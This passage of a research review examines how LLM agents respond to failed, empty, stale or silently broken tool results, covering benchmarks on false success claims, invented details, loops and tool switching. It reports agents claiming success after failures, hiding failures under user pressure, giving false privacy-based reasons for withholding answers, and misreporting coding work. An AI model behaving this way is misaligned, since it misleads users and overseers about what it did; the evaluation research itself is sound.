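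The system prompts in popular agent frameworks didn't prevent the problem. The rate was 12.1% with the prompt from smolagents, 13.4% with LlamaIndex's and 24.7% with CrewAI's, which has the most forceful instruction to give a final answer. The last two figures come from a slightly different procedure, so the ranking is only approximate. Sethi and colleagues examined the prompts of nine frameworks and found no instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

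### Visible failures under pressure

A model may not report an explicit error honestly if the user pushes for something else. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks in which the model sees the user's request and a record of a failed tool call, and then only has to reply. There are 20 tasks each for failed retrievals, missing attachments, crashed programs, denied permissions and stale data. All the failures are visible to the model, so the test concerns explicit failures. The prompts are neutral in a fifth of the tasks. In the rest, the user expects a particular answer, is in a hurry, demands a choice between options, or asks the model to hide the failure.

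Six models answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions, for 3,600 responses, which people then scored. With no special instructions, the models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses and invented details in 28.3%. An instruction to be transparent and a required evidence format both lowered these rates. The newest models did not do best:

| Model | False success, no special instructions |
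|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% |
| Ministral 8B 3.0 | 29.5% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% |

The overall rate of false success mostly reflects how readily a model complies when the user demands a choice or asks it to hide the failure. For the three models tested first (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Nemotron Super 3), the rate was 85.0% when the user demanded a choice and close to zero when the prompt was neutral, urgent or suggested an expected answer. These three averaged 28.5% over five equally large groups of tasks, so the rate for requests to hide the failure must have been at most 57.5%. If a user insists on a choice between A and B, a model that picks one has arguably done as asked, but the scoring rules count the choice as unsupported. The sixfold difference in overall rate between Claude Sonnet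 5 and Llama 3.1 8B therefore doesn't mean that Claude Sonnet 5 is six times as dishonest whenever a tool fails.

The results on the neutral tasks match Sethi's finding that models nearly always report a failure they have been told about. The results on the pressured tasks show that a model can also misreport a failure it knows about. However, the different kinds of pressure were tested on different tasks, so the wording may not be the only cause. Zhu and colleagues also don't report checking how closely two people would agree on the scores.

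### Blaming a safety rule

An agent that receives an empty result can also mislead the user about why it has no answer. In Singh's experiment, agents based on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models made 30 routine requests to 12 tools. Each tool returned an HTTP success code with one of four payloads: an empty list, a null value, an unexplained error code, or a record containing only an ID number. Of the 480 runs, 84 ended in technical errors, mostly because a Llama model kept retrying. Singh classed 56.6% of the answers from the other 396 runs as fabrication and 43.2% as honest.

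The 56.6% is far above Sethi's 8.1% for empty results, and differing definitions probably explain much of the gap. Singh counts "no transactions found" as fabrication if the agent presents it as a real result. One answer classed as fabrication told the user that "there is no profile data available" for a certain ID. One classed as honest said that the agent had been unable to retrieve the profile, and that the data might not be available or the ID might be wrong. The second answer is better because it leaves both explanations open. But a working tool also returns an empty list with a success code when there is no record, so the first answer is overconfident rather than invented. The 56.6% therefore doesn't mean that agents made up customer profiles in more than half of the runs.

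In one of the 396 runs, the agent gave a false reason for not answering. Singh then added a sentence to the system prompt telling agents to prioritise privacy and not to share restricted, confidential or unauthorised information. With that sentence added, agents gave false reasons in 15 of 380 runs (3.95%). Asked for a patient's allergies, for example, an agent replied that it could not access medical records "due to privacy and security protocols", although the tool had returned nothing useful. Nine of the 15 cases involved medical records and the others involved contracts, user profiles and staff files, while none involved orders, balances or stock.

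The increase is statistically clear, but its size is uncertain because the first condition produced only one case. The added sentence also gave agents a real rule about confidential information, so they misapplied a rule rather than inventing a reason from nothing. Sethi and colleagues, whose prompts lacked Singh's safety sentence, found false reasons of all kinds in at most 1.7% of responses. Even so, this error can harm whoever runs the system. A made-up balance may prompt a complaint, but a refusal on privacy grounds looks like correct behaviour, so nobody will look for the broken tool behind it.

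### Stale results

Stale reads have received much less attention. Kaynar's nine faults don't include one, and Zhu and colleagues report no separate rate for their 20 stale-data tasks. Sethi provides the best figures. The model passed on a stale or expired value without a warning, or gave a false reason for withholding it, in 6 of 86 responses with the neutral prompt and 16 of 86 when told to rely on the tool's value. Telling the model to trust the tool may be especially harmful here, because a stale value has the right form and was once true. But a stricter version of the same instruction produced only 9 cases, so the effect is uncertain. Sethi's category also mixes outdated values with unavailable ones.

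An agent can also act on stale data when the tool works correctly. For example, it may read a price, work on something else for an hour, and then use the old price because it is still in its context. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) argues that models without a sense of elapsed time can either rely on outdated results or call tools again for facts that haven't changed. The paper describes this as a gap in existing tests of tool use.

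How long a result stays good depends on what it describes. If a value changes at random times, on average once every *T* hours, the probability that it is still the same after *t* hours is

e^(−*t*/*T*).

A fare that changes every two hours on average has a 78% chance of being unchanged after half an hour and a 5% chance after six hours. For a date of birth, the chance stays at practically 100%. To estimate this, an agent needs a rough idea of the average time between changes (*T*), which it may have from general knowledge, and of the result's age (*t*), which it can't know unless the harness puts the time into its context. A test of stale reads should therefore include results with and without a timestamp. Agents that reuse old fares equally often in both cases are ignoring evidence, while agents that stop when they see the timestamp only lacked information.

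Research on agents' long-term memory offers some further evidence, though it concerns stored notes rather than results straight from a tool. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) describes 55 difficult episodes in which the retrieved notes included the correct, latest value. The agent acted on that value in only 30 of them, so supplying fresh data may not be enough. In a test with added stale records, one memory system that used a language model to extract facts accepted bad records that a version with text patterns had rejected because the patterns were more rigid.

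Scoring also needs care because an agent can mention an old value without being misled by it, as when it cites last week's balance to answer a question about last week. *PACMI* (2026), a study of how to remove outdated memories, tells its judge to count an answer as stale only if it relies on the old information as though it were current. The judge records separately whether the agent corrects a user whose question assumes something outdated. The same rules would suit a test of stale tool results.

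### What the laboratories test

Most of the models in these experiments are well behind the current frontier, but some developers run related tests on their newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the Broken Search Tool test, in which the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The test measures how often the model's final message fails to acknowledge this. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. On a slightly revised version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna.

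These ratios show a large improvement within one generation, but not how often the newer models still fail. A second test used coding tasks chosen to get the model to misreport its work, for example by claiming to have done something it hadn't. GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions it uses in its own products to discourage such behaviour, so users of those products should see lower rates.

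*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports how models respond when a prompt asks them to use a tool they don't have. Claude Mythos Preview scored 84.8%, where higher is better, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier model. Earlier models had often made up both a tool call and its result, such as a reply from a database, while Mythos Preview said that it lacked the tool and suggested an alternative. On prompts that refer to missing material, such as a file nobody attached, Mythos Preview scored 93.8%, up from 80.8%.

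In both companies' tests, the tool is missing, which a model can determine from its list of tools without judging the quality of any result. A silent version of OpenAI's test would keep the search tool but have it accept every query and return no matches. The model would then have to infer that the tool might not be working before it could report the limitation.

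## Counting repeated calls and finding their cause

An agent whose search tool finds nothing can send the same query again, reword it, or do something else and return to the query later. Researchers count all of these as repetition, but they define it so differently that rates from different studies are hard to compare. A high rate can also mean different things, because repeating a call is sometimes the agent's best option.

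### What to count

The strictest measure counts only identical repeats, in which the agent calls the same tool with the same arguments. A looser one also counts calls to the same tool with changed arguments. Kraishan used both, and counted a trial if it had three or more such calls in a row after the fault:

| Fault | Same tool, any arguments | Same tool, same arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted value | 22.2% | 0.8% |
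| Timeout | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Renamed parameter | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Missing tool | 12.5% | 1.1% |

Repetition affected up to 22.2% of trials by one measure and at most 1.8% by the other. Most of the repeats had changed arguments, and some may have been ordinary work, such as messaging three colleagues, which takes three calls to the same tool. Kraishan didn't apply either measure to clean runs, so we can't tell how much of the 22.2% the faults caused.

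The low rates for identical calls are weak evidence of how agents respond to a tool that stays broken. Each fault occurred only once, so a single identical retry could succeed, which left the agent little reason to make more.

A third measure also considers what the tool returned. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, studied agents on long tasks and looked for steps that brought no new information. Let *a*ₜ be the call at step *t*, ignoring differences in spacing and argument order, and let *o*ₜ be the response. Step *t* is a loop if

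(*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ) = (*a*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ) for some earlier step *i* < *t*.

The cause of repeated calls can be anywhere earlier in the run. In one example, an agent based on Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It asked for the next unvisited server three times. The tool was working properly, but it returned the same coordinates each time because the agent hadn't marked that server as visited.

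When the harness summarised the history to save space, 24.9% of Qwen3-8B's steps were loops. Another 10.6% repeated an earlier call but got a new response. A count of identical calls would have included both, even though three in ten of these repeats were informative.

Even this measure can miss a loop of writes that do nothing. Suppose a calendar returns "accepted: true" and a new event number every time, but never stores the event. Five identical calls would not count as a loop because each would get a different response. The measure would also count sensible polling of a job as a loop if the job's status is still "pending".

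### When a retry makes sense

Each failed retry is evidence that a fault is persistent rather than transient. Suppose that a fraction *q* of faults are persistent, and that a retry clears a transient fault half the time, as in Kaynar and colleagues' experiments. After *k* failed retries, the probability that the fault is persistent is

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.5ᵏ).

If *q* is 20%, this probability is 33% after one failed retry, 67% after three and 89% after five. The chance that the next retry works falls from 40% at the start to 17% after three failures and 6% after five, so the first retry is worth making, but the sixth probably wastes a step.

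The random failures in Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, show how misleading a raw count can be. Their benchmark tests agents on simulated websites, and in one condition clicks and text entries failed with probability 0.35. Human testers completed every task, in 10.3 steps on average compared with 7.0 when everything worked. Repeating each failed action until it worked would take about

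7 / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 10.8 steps,

so the testers probably did something like that. If all seven actions can fail, someone who follows this policy will repeat at least one of them in 1 − 0.65⁷ ≈ 95% of tasks. The AI agents repeated an action in 83.2% of their runs, which on its own is no sign of a problem.

If an update is merely delayed, rereading is safer than repeating the write, but it helps only after some time has passed.

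To separate sensible retries from loops, an experimenter can make transient and persistent versions of a fault that look the same to the agent, then measure what share of the agents that have made *k* failed retries make another. If agents learn from the failures, this share should fall as *k* grows, while a flat or rising share suggests a loop. The experimenter should also log whether the agent waited between calls or did anything else that could change the result. When the fault is a write that has no effect, the count should start only once the agent has seen that the change is missing.

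### Rates in other settings

Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 149 tasks with up to 100 steps per run. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report on tests by AI safety institutes and other government bodies. In part of the exercise, two unnamed open models had to solve security puzzles by finding a hidden string. Chen and colleagues used coding problems that an agent solves through tool calls in up to 30 turns.

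| Setting | What counts as repetition | Runs with repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, working sites | Two identical actions in a row | 58.4% |
| Same, actions fail at random | Two identical actions in a row | 83.2% |
| Same, one click no longer opens an item | Two identical actions in a row | 96.0% |
| Seah and colleagues, Model F | Three identical calls in a row | 12.4% |
| Same, Model E | Three identical calls in a row | 28.9% |
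| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, full history | Same call and response as any earlier step | 29.0% |
| Same, summarised history | Same call and response as any earlier step | 57.3% |

The third row is closest to a silent no-effect action. A single click that would normally open something only selected it, and the agent had to discover that it needed a double click. Agents passed 26.2% of the checkpoints in these tasks, compared with 54.3% on working sites. One agent performed the same action 92 times in a row. But an agent on a working site also repeated an action 54 times in a row, so the altered click can't be the only cause of repetition.

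Even with the new rule written on the page, agents repeated actions in 96.6% of runs and passed only 31.3% of the checkpoints. A lack of information therefore explains little of the repetition. Bai and colleagues conclude that agents keep acting on a mistaken idea instead of adapting to what they see.

The agents' runs lasted 91 steps on average, which gave them many chances to repeat an action at least once, so the 96.0% doesn't mean that they did little else. If the reported total of 4,874 repeats covers all eight models, each run had about four. The true number may be higher, because clicking the same button first by its label and then by its screen position counts as two different actions.

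Seah and colleagues injected no faults, although some of their test environments had problems such as missing files and blocked internet access. Model E repeated itself more than twice as often as Model F but tended to solve more tasks. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs, compared with fewer than 10% for Model E. A model that quits early has fewer chances to repeat itself, so a low repetition rate can partly reflect giving up.

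They also compared the wording of consecutive reasoning steps, and flagged a run if two consecutive steps shared more than 75% of their combined distinct words. This happened in 55.3% of Model E's runs and 3.6% of Model F's. In one case, Model E wrote in two consecutive turns that it was giving up because the system did not respond to tool calls, and it called the tool for giving up both times.

In Chen and colleagues' data, runs with loops failed more often. Qwen3-8B, with a summarised history, failed 84.9% of its runs with a loop and 67.7% of those without. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 47.6% of its runs with a loop and 11.7% of those without. Difficult tasks probably cause both loops and failures, so these gaps don't show how much harm the loops do.

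### How much is copying?

An agent may repeat a failed call because it doesn't understand the error, or because language models tend to reproduce text already in their context. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) separated these explanations by measuring how likely a model is to write a particular call.

Let *C* be the context before the call, *a* a call that fails, and π(*a* | *C*) the probability that the model writes *a* in that context. The harness then adds the call and its error message to the context. Gumaan defines the corrective gain as

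*G* = log π(*a* | *C*) − log π(*a* | *C*, *a*, error).

*G* is positive if the record of the failure makes the model less likely to write the call again, and negative if it makes the model more likely to. To split *G* into two parts, Gumaan replaced the error message with "Call recorded.", a neutral response that reports neither success nor failure:

copying = log π(*a* | *C*, *a*, neutral) − log π(*a* | *C*)

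meaning = log π(*a* | *C*, *a*, error) − log π(*a* | *C*, *a*, neutral)

When we add these, the two neutral terms cancel, which leaves

copying + meaning = −*G*.

For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the copying term averaged 9.91 and the meaning term averaged 4.00, both in natural-log units, so *G* was −13.91. Having the call in the context with a neutral response multiplied the call's probability by e^9.91, or about 20,000. Replacing the neutral response with the error multiplied it by another e^4.00, or about 55, for a total factor of about 1.1 million.

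The failed calls were extremely unlikely to begin with. Gumaan also compared each one with the correct call and two other wrong calls. The failed call's share of the four calls' combined probability rose from 1.3% before the failure to 60.2% after it. If Qwen2.5-0.5B always chose the most likely next piece of text, it would produce the failed call word for word in 3% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

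Surprisingly, the meaning term is positive, so the error message made a repeat more likely than the neutral response did. Gumaan suggests this is because an error message usually names the tool and the argument again.

Averaged over six models, the chance of repeating the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54 among the four candidates, and copying accounted for 83% of the effect. Word-for-word repeats rose from 0% to 19% of cases. The tasks took place in a simulated office with twelve tools. Gumaan created the failing calls by breaking correct ones, for example by removing an argument. In a second test, which used program repair tasks and three of the models, error messages slightly discouraged repetition, but copying had a far stronger effect.

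Several variations support the copying explanation:

- When the record showed the failure of a different wrong call, the log-probability of the original call was 13.7 lower, out of an average total effect of 17.4.
- A second failure of the same call raised the log-probability of another repeat by 3.3, and three failures raised it by 4.0 compared with one.
- An instruction not to repeat failed calls made no measurable difference.
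- Rewriting the failure record to leave out the call removed about three quarters of the effect.

The neutral response most closely matches a tool that accepts a call, does nothing and doesn't report whether the call worked. Some silent failures return a success message instead, like the calendar's "accepted: true", and Gumaan also tested a success message. The log-probability of writing the same call again rose by an average of 14.5 after the neutral response, 16.6 after the success message and 17.4 after the error. For these small models, the presence of the call in the context affected repetition far more than the response did. However, Gumaan inserted the neutral and success messages into the context, so the test measures a tendency to repeat a call and doesn't show how an agent would handle a tool that does nothing over a whole task.

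### Why deleting the record makes things worse

Removing failed calls from the context made an agent repeat them more often, the opposite of what we would expect if copying caused the repeats. Gumaan tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on 24 tasks, letting the agent choose its own actions for up to six steps. When the context kept failed calls and their errors, 31% of failed calls exactly repeated an earlier failed call. When the harness deleted each failed call and its error, the share rose to 80%, which is close to the maximum because the first failure in a run can't be a repeat. Each deletion restored the earlier context, and the agent always chose the most likely text, so it made the same call again.

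Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger model. They had Qwen3-8B choose its next action at 300 points taken from runs with summarised histories, with or without the record of its latest completed call. It repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it. In a separate test at points where the agent had looped, a one-line note of the call and its result worked almost as well as the full record.

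These results are compatible with the negative corrective gain because the tests start from different calls. In Gumaan's probability test, the researcher wrote the failing call, which was not any model's most likely output, so putting it in the context gave the models something new to copy. In the free runs, the failed call was the agent's own first choice, and deleting the record made it the first choice again. The rise from 0.06 to 0.54 therefore doesn't show that agents would repeat their own mistakes less often without a record of them.

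A record of earlier calls doesn't always prevent repeats either. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history. With summarised histories, in 25.2% of runs it repeated a call that was still in its context word for word.

### What is known about larger models

Gumaan tested models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than those behind most serious agents. Within each family, the effect weakened as model size increased. In the SmolLM2 family, *G* was −23.9 for the 135-million-parameter model and −13.9 for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. The larger models copied less, but they didn't make better use of the error message. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan rejects it as a prediction.

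Larger models still repeat themselves. With summarised histories, Qwen3-8B looped in 57.3% of Chen and colleagues' runs, Qwen3-14B in 42.9% and Qwen3-32B in 38.5%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite looped in 34.0% of runs with its full history and 47.1% with a summarised one. With full histories, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped least of the three Gemini models compared, but summarising its history made loops 2.9 times as common.

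None of these studies separates the effect of copying from the effect of meaning in a larger model, so the cause of the repeats is unknown. Xu and colleagues' agents did copy outdated calls from their own history, but those calls had worked before, so the same agents might not copy a call they had just seen fail.

### False observations and fewer loops

If agents repeat themselves because nothing in their context changes, even false information might break a loop. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, found some evidence for this with a mechanical puzzle that has four moving parts that can block one another. The agent has to work out which ones to move before it can release the target part.

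OpenAI's o1 first tried to solve the puzzle with a robot arm. It succeeded in eight of ten trials whether it received camera images or an exact description of each part's position. Its successful trials took up to 11 steps with images and up to 15 with the description, although it misread the result of a move more often with images (21.7% of the time, compared with 4.9%).

They then simulated the puzzle with GPT-4o and reversed the reported result of each move with a fixed probability. With accurate reports, the agent solved the puzzle in 7 of 30 trials, and about 80% of the trials contained a loop, meaning a sequence of three or more moves that occurred at least twice. When 40% of the reports were false, the success rate was 2.85 times as high, or about 20 trials in 30, and loops were about 26% less common. The success rate fell again when more of the reports were false.

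Zenkri and Brock suggest that when the agent tries to move a blocked part, the state stays the same and nothing prompts it to try something else. The action has no effect but is reported accurately, so the agent could see each time that the move had failed. A false report at least changes the next context.

The correlation of −0.69 between loops and success is weaker evidence than it looks. A trial ends when the agent solves the puzzle, so an agent that succeeds quickly has little time to loop. Each noise level also had only 30 trials, and both models are old.

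More varied behaviour doesn't always help. When Seah and colleagues raised Model E's temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, the number of distinct tool calls rose by 142%, but the model's average score fell by 39%. When Gumaan blocked exact repeats, those repeats fell from 31% to 8% of failed calls, but the agent solved no more tasks. In one run, the agent kept making the same failed call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument.

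## Testing whether the agent switches to a tool that works

An agent that stops repeating a failed call can still fail the task by giving up or by continuing without the missing result. A switching test measures whether it finds another way to complete the task. The task must therefore have another valid route, as Kaynar and colleagues' tasks did, and the experimenter needs a list of all such routes. Without that list, an agent that replaces a failed tool with a chain of three others may seem to be calling tools aimlessly, and the experimenter can't tell how many calls a good recovery should take.

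An agent that calls every available tool is harder to detect, because it can pass the test without noticing that a tool has failed. Suppose a task can use any of three weather services, and one has stopped working. An agent that always queries all three will still get its forecast and pass. An agent that tries its usual service, sees it fail and switches to another will also pass. To tell the two apart, the experimenter can count wasted calls, add a run in which the usual service keeps working, or preferably do both.

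### A benchmark that lists every route

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. To create a task, a language model first assembles a graph of tool calls, in which each arrow shows one tool's output going to another. All valid routes through the graph are listed before a model writes a matching user request. A hundred tasks are a single chain of tools with no alternative. In another hundred, one step has a direct substitute. In the third group, a different chain of tools can replace part of the route, and the last group combines several such choices in longer tasks.

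Each task runs once with working tools and once with each of four faults. Two faults are explicit errors, one transient ("Service Temporarily Unavailable") and one persistent ("Tool Permanently Removed"). The other two are wrong values, returned either on the first call only or on every call. When a task has alternative tools, the fault affects only the one the agent tries first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck.

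The silent faults in ToolMaze corrupt data rather than remove the effect of an action. Zhu and colleagues designed them to be detectable by common sense, such as a negative price or a forecast for Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing. The closest case to a lost write is a booking confirmation with no booking number. Even there, the response contains a clue to the fault, which most no-effect writes don't provide.

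The recovery rate is the share of runs with a valid recovery, out of those in which the fault fired. A valid recovery means a retry that clears a transient fault, a switch to another route, or a decision to stop when there is no other route. The recovery cost measures efficiency. If an agent makes *c* tool calls from the faulty response to the end of the task, and the fewest possible is *c*\*, then a successful run costs

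1 − *c*\*/max(*c*, *c*\*),

and a failed run costs 1. An agent that makes six calls where three would do has a cost of 0.5.

These are the success rates, in percent, for six of the nine models when the prompt doesn't warn them about faults:

| Model | Working tools | Transient error | Persistent error | Transient wrong value | Persistent wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
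| GLM-5.1 | 75.8 | 60.0 | 32.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8 | 68.0 | 34.8 | 12.0 | 9.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 22.8 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 42.3 | 18.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 28 points to an error that a single retry would have cleared, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost fewer than two. Every model failed when a tool returned a wrong value, even when calling the tool again would have returned the right one.

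### Switching is easier than noticing

The columns for persistent faults average over tasks that call for different responses. Splitting them up shows much more about switching. There are 100 tasks in each row, so the figures are both counts and percentages:

| What can replace the failed tool | Claude Sonnet 4.6: working / error / wrong value | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: working / error / wrong value |
|---|---|---|
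| Nothing | 87 / 6 / 3 | 82 / 5 / 0 |
| A direct substitute | 81 / 55 / 7 | 74 / 68 / 21 |
| A different chain of tools | 79 / 23 / 6 | 74 / 38 / 7 |
| Several choices, longer task | 61 / 24 / 8 | 49 / 28 / 11 |

The second row is the best test of a simple switch. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 68 tasks after a persistent error, nearly as many as with working tools, so it can clearly switch when it knows that it has to. With a wrong value it completed only 21, although the same substitutes were available. Most of that loss must come from failing to notice the bad value or to act on it. (Some successes may not be switches at all, since one published example of success in this row shows an agent that halted.)

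Switching is much harder when the replacement is a chain of tools. Even when they received an explicit error, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 23 of these tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 38.

I would put little weight on the first row. When there is no alternative tool, the right response is to stop, and an agent fails if it uses later tools in the chain. But the standard prompt includes an instruction to complete every part of the request and nothing about stopping. An agent that did what it could and told the user which step had failed might get no credit.

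Recovery cost also doesn't measure how long an agent kept trying in a failed run, because every failed run scores 1, whether the agent made one more call or twenty. In the second row, the reported rates imply that the explicit error occurred in 94 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 100 runs, and the average recovery cost was 0.268. At least 26 of those 94 runs failed, which accounts for 0.26 of the average and leaves at most 0.008 for wasted calls in the runs that succeeded. So when this model switched tools, it wasted few calls. Zhu and colleagues conclude that complex tasks trap agents in futile trial and error, but a high recovery cost can't establish that.

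The average also assigns a cost of zero to runs in which the fault never occurred, which makes weak models look better than they are. Under persistent errors, Qwen3.5-397B has a lower cost than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.58 compared with 0.64), even though it succeeds about half as often.

### The 37-point gap and the effect of scale

The paper's main result is that recovery falls by about 37 percentage points when failures are implicit. This figure comes from runs with a prompt that warned agents about faults. The recovery rate was lower with wrong values than with explicit errors, by 53.75 points for transient faults and 20.54 points for persistent faults, which gives a mean of 37.15.

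Average recovery was about 60% after explicit errors but 23% after wrong values, a relative drop of more than three fifths. For the seven models other than GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap is about 40 points with or without the warning in the prompt. The gap is smaller for persistent faults because agents already recover poorly from explicit persistent errors, not because they handle silent ones better.

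Recovery also seems to improve more slowly with model size than ordinary success does. Zhu and colleagues fitted a line to six open-weight models and found that a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a 17.85-point increase in success with working tools, but only a 4.88-point increase in recovery. Six models from four developers are weak evidence for a trend, and the two most comparable models, the Qwen3.5 models with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, performed almost the same. Success with working tools was 41.5% for the smaller model and 42.0% for the larger, and recovery without the warning was 29.5% and 29.6%. Much of the fitted trend may therefore reflect differences between developers.

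### Working tools that the agent has already found

An agent can fail to switch to working tools even when they are available. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, which the agent must find by searching. Each task needs at least five tool calls. In the blocked version, the search secretly replaces some of the needed tools with lookalikes but leaves at least one way to complete the task. A lookalike may return an explicit error, return a useless value such as a refund status of "tuna", or openly do a related but different job.

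With the same tools blocked each time, every model in the comparison was least accurate when it received useless values, which are corrupted data, as in ToolMaze. When Liu and colleagues mixed the three kinds of lookalike, agents passed the bad value into a later call in 42.2% of silent failures, and GPT-5.4 did so in 55.9%. As expected, they never passed on an error message, since text like "endpoint unavailable" can't be used as an order number.

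In failed runs with blocked tools, 71.1% of the calls that made no progress came after the agent had found a tool that would have advanced the task. Agents tended to favor tools from recent searches, which received 63.6% of these unproductive calls. When a useful tool was available, the agent had found it more than two searches earlier in 43.2% of cases. The same pattern appeared when no tools were blocked, so it is a general weakness in choosing tools, and faults make its effects worse.

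Tasks were again harder when the workaround was longer. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of tasks with nothing blocked, about 30% in the standard blocked setting, and 11.4% when only the longest route remained. Urging agents to continue after a wrong answer raised accuracy by less than five percentage points for most models.

The models' failed runs ended in different ways. In the blocked setting, 80.6% of GPT-5.4's failures ended with it saying that it couldn't find the answer, although it had been told in the prompt that every task was solvable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave a wrong value in 65.9% of its failures and Llama-3.3-70B in 71.7%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without reaching an answer in 85.1% of its failures. These failures count equally in an accuracy score, but a user would much rather be told that the model couldn't find the answer than be given a wrong one.

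In one run, GPT-5.4 switched tools after an explicit error but not after the silent failure that followed. The agent needed an account reference, and the first tool it called returned the error. It then tried a tool with nearly the same name, which returned "aaabbbundefined", and gave that to the user as the answer.

### When the reliable tool changes mid-session

In these two benchmarks, the agent has little reason to favour the tool that fails. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) first lets agents learn which tools work, then changes which ones do. The design comes from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. In the main experiment, an agent handles scheduling requests with three groups of five tools. All the groups do the same job and have neutral descriptions, but only one group is reliable at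 a time.

The change is unannounced, but a call to a tool that no longer works returns a failure message. The test therefore measures how agents respond to visible errors, and doesn't directly measure their response to silent failures.

Group A is reliable for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then continues the same session in three branches. In one, A becomes reliable again; in another, C becomes reliable for the first time; and in the third, the no-shift control, B stays reliable. The two branches with a change split again after turn 65, and the longest paths run to turn 90. Because the branches share their first 40 turns, differences between them come from the change or from random variation.

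To measure accuracy, Ye takes the share of calls that go to the reliable group in each period after a scheduled boundary, *s*ₖ, and multiplies the shares:

Φ = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₖ.

An agent that divides its calls equally among the three groups has a share of one third in each period, so its Φ is 1/9 after two periods, even if it completes every request. Ye reports completion separately, counting a turn as complete if the agent calls at least one reliable tool, uses the necessary supporting tools and takes no forbidden action.

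The table gives the share of calls to the reliable group after turn 40, followed by the share of turns completed, averaged over 16 runs per model:

| Model | B stays reliable | Back to A | First use of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% / 94% | 53% / 75% | 40% / 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70% / 80% | 74% / 74% | 23% / 39% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 40% / 100% | 82% / 99% | 17% / 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% / 98% | 52% / 100% | 25% / 87% |

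DeepSeek-V4-Pro's averages don't reflect its typical run. In most runs it stuck to one group, so its share was close to 100% if that group was the reliable one and close to zero if it wasn't. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also settled into routines, and after the change to C it called no reliable tool in 57% of turns.

GPT-5.5, by contrast, almost always called the reliable group but called others as well, and it used the same combination of groups throughout a period only 9% of the time. After the return to A, it had a completion rate of 100%, but 52% of its calls went to the reliable group, the same share as in the control, where nothing had changed. The completion rate therefore doesn't show that it switched. The extra calls it usually made happened to protect it from the change. They protected it less when C became reliable after a return to A, and GPT-5.5 completed only 69% of turns.

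The share does not depend on the order of the calls, so an agent that tries a broken tool first on every turn, reads the error and then calls the right one scores 50%, the same as an agent that calls both whatever the first returns. Calling every group is also harmless only because Ye's tools are simulated; an agent that did this with three working payment services might pay three times.

Tool descriptions can strongly affect an agent's behaviour. In two other domains, Ye described the tool groups either as parts of one service or as rival providers. On cloud-storage tasks, GPT-5.5 called all five groups per turn when they were described as parts of one service, but an average of 1.15 when they were described as rivals. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also called fewer groups under the rival description, but it tended to settle on one that didn't work. An explicit policy of switching after failures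 also changed some models' behaviour. Some apparent rigidity or indecision may therefore come from a reasonable reading of the tool descriptions.

### When tools trade names

A tool can also fail silently because its name now refers to a different tool. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 28 tools with meaningless names, so they must learn by trial what each one does. Each session has five tasks. In one condition, the benchmark shuffles seven of the names among their tools before each new task, without telling the agent. A call to one of these names may then return an argument error or a normal-looking result from a different tool.

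Across 15 models, the share of sessions in which the agent solved all five tasks fell from 32% to 23% when tool names moved. The paper also reports a larger fall, from 93% to 3%, but that comparison starts from tools with ordinary names and adds random timeouts and time limits. Claude Sonnet 5 solved every task in both conditions, so the best models could usually find the tool again.

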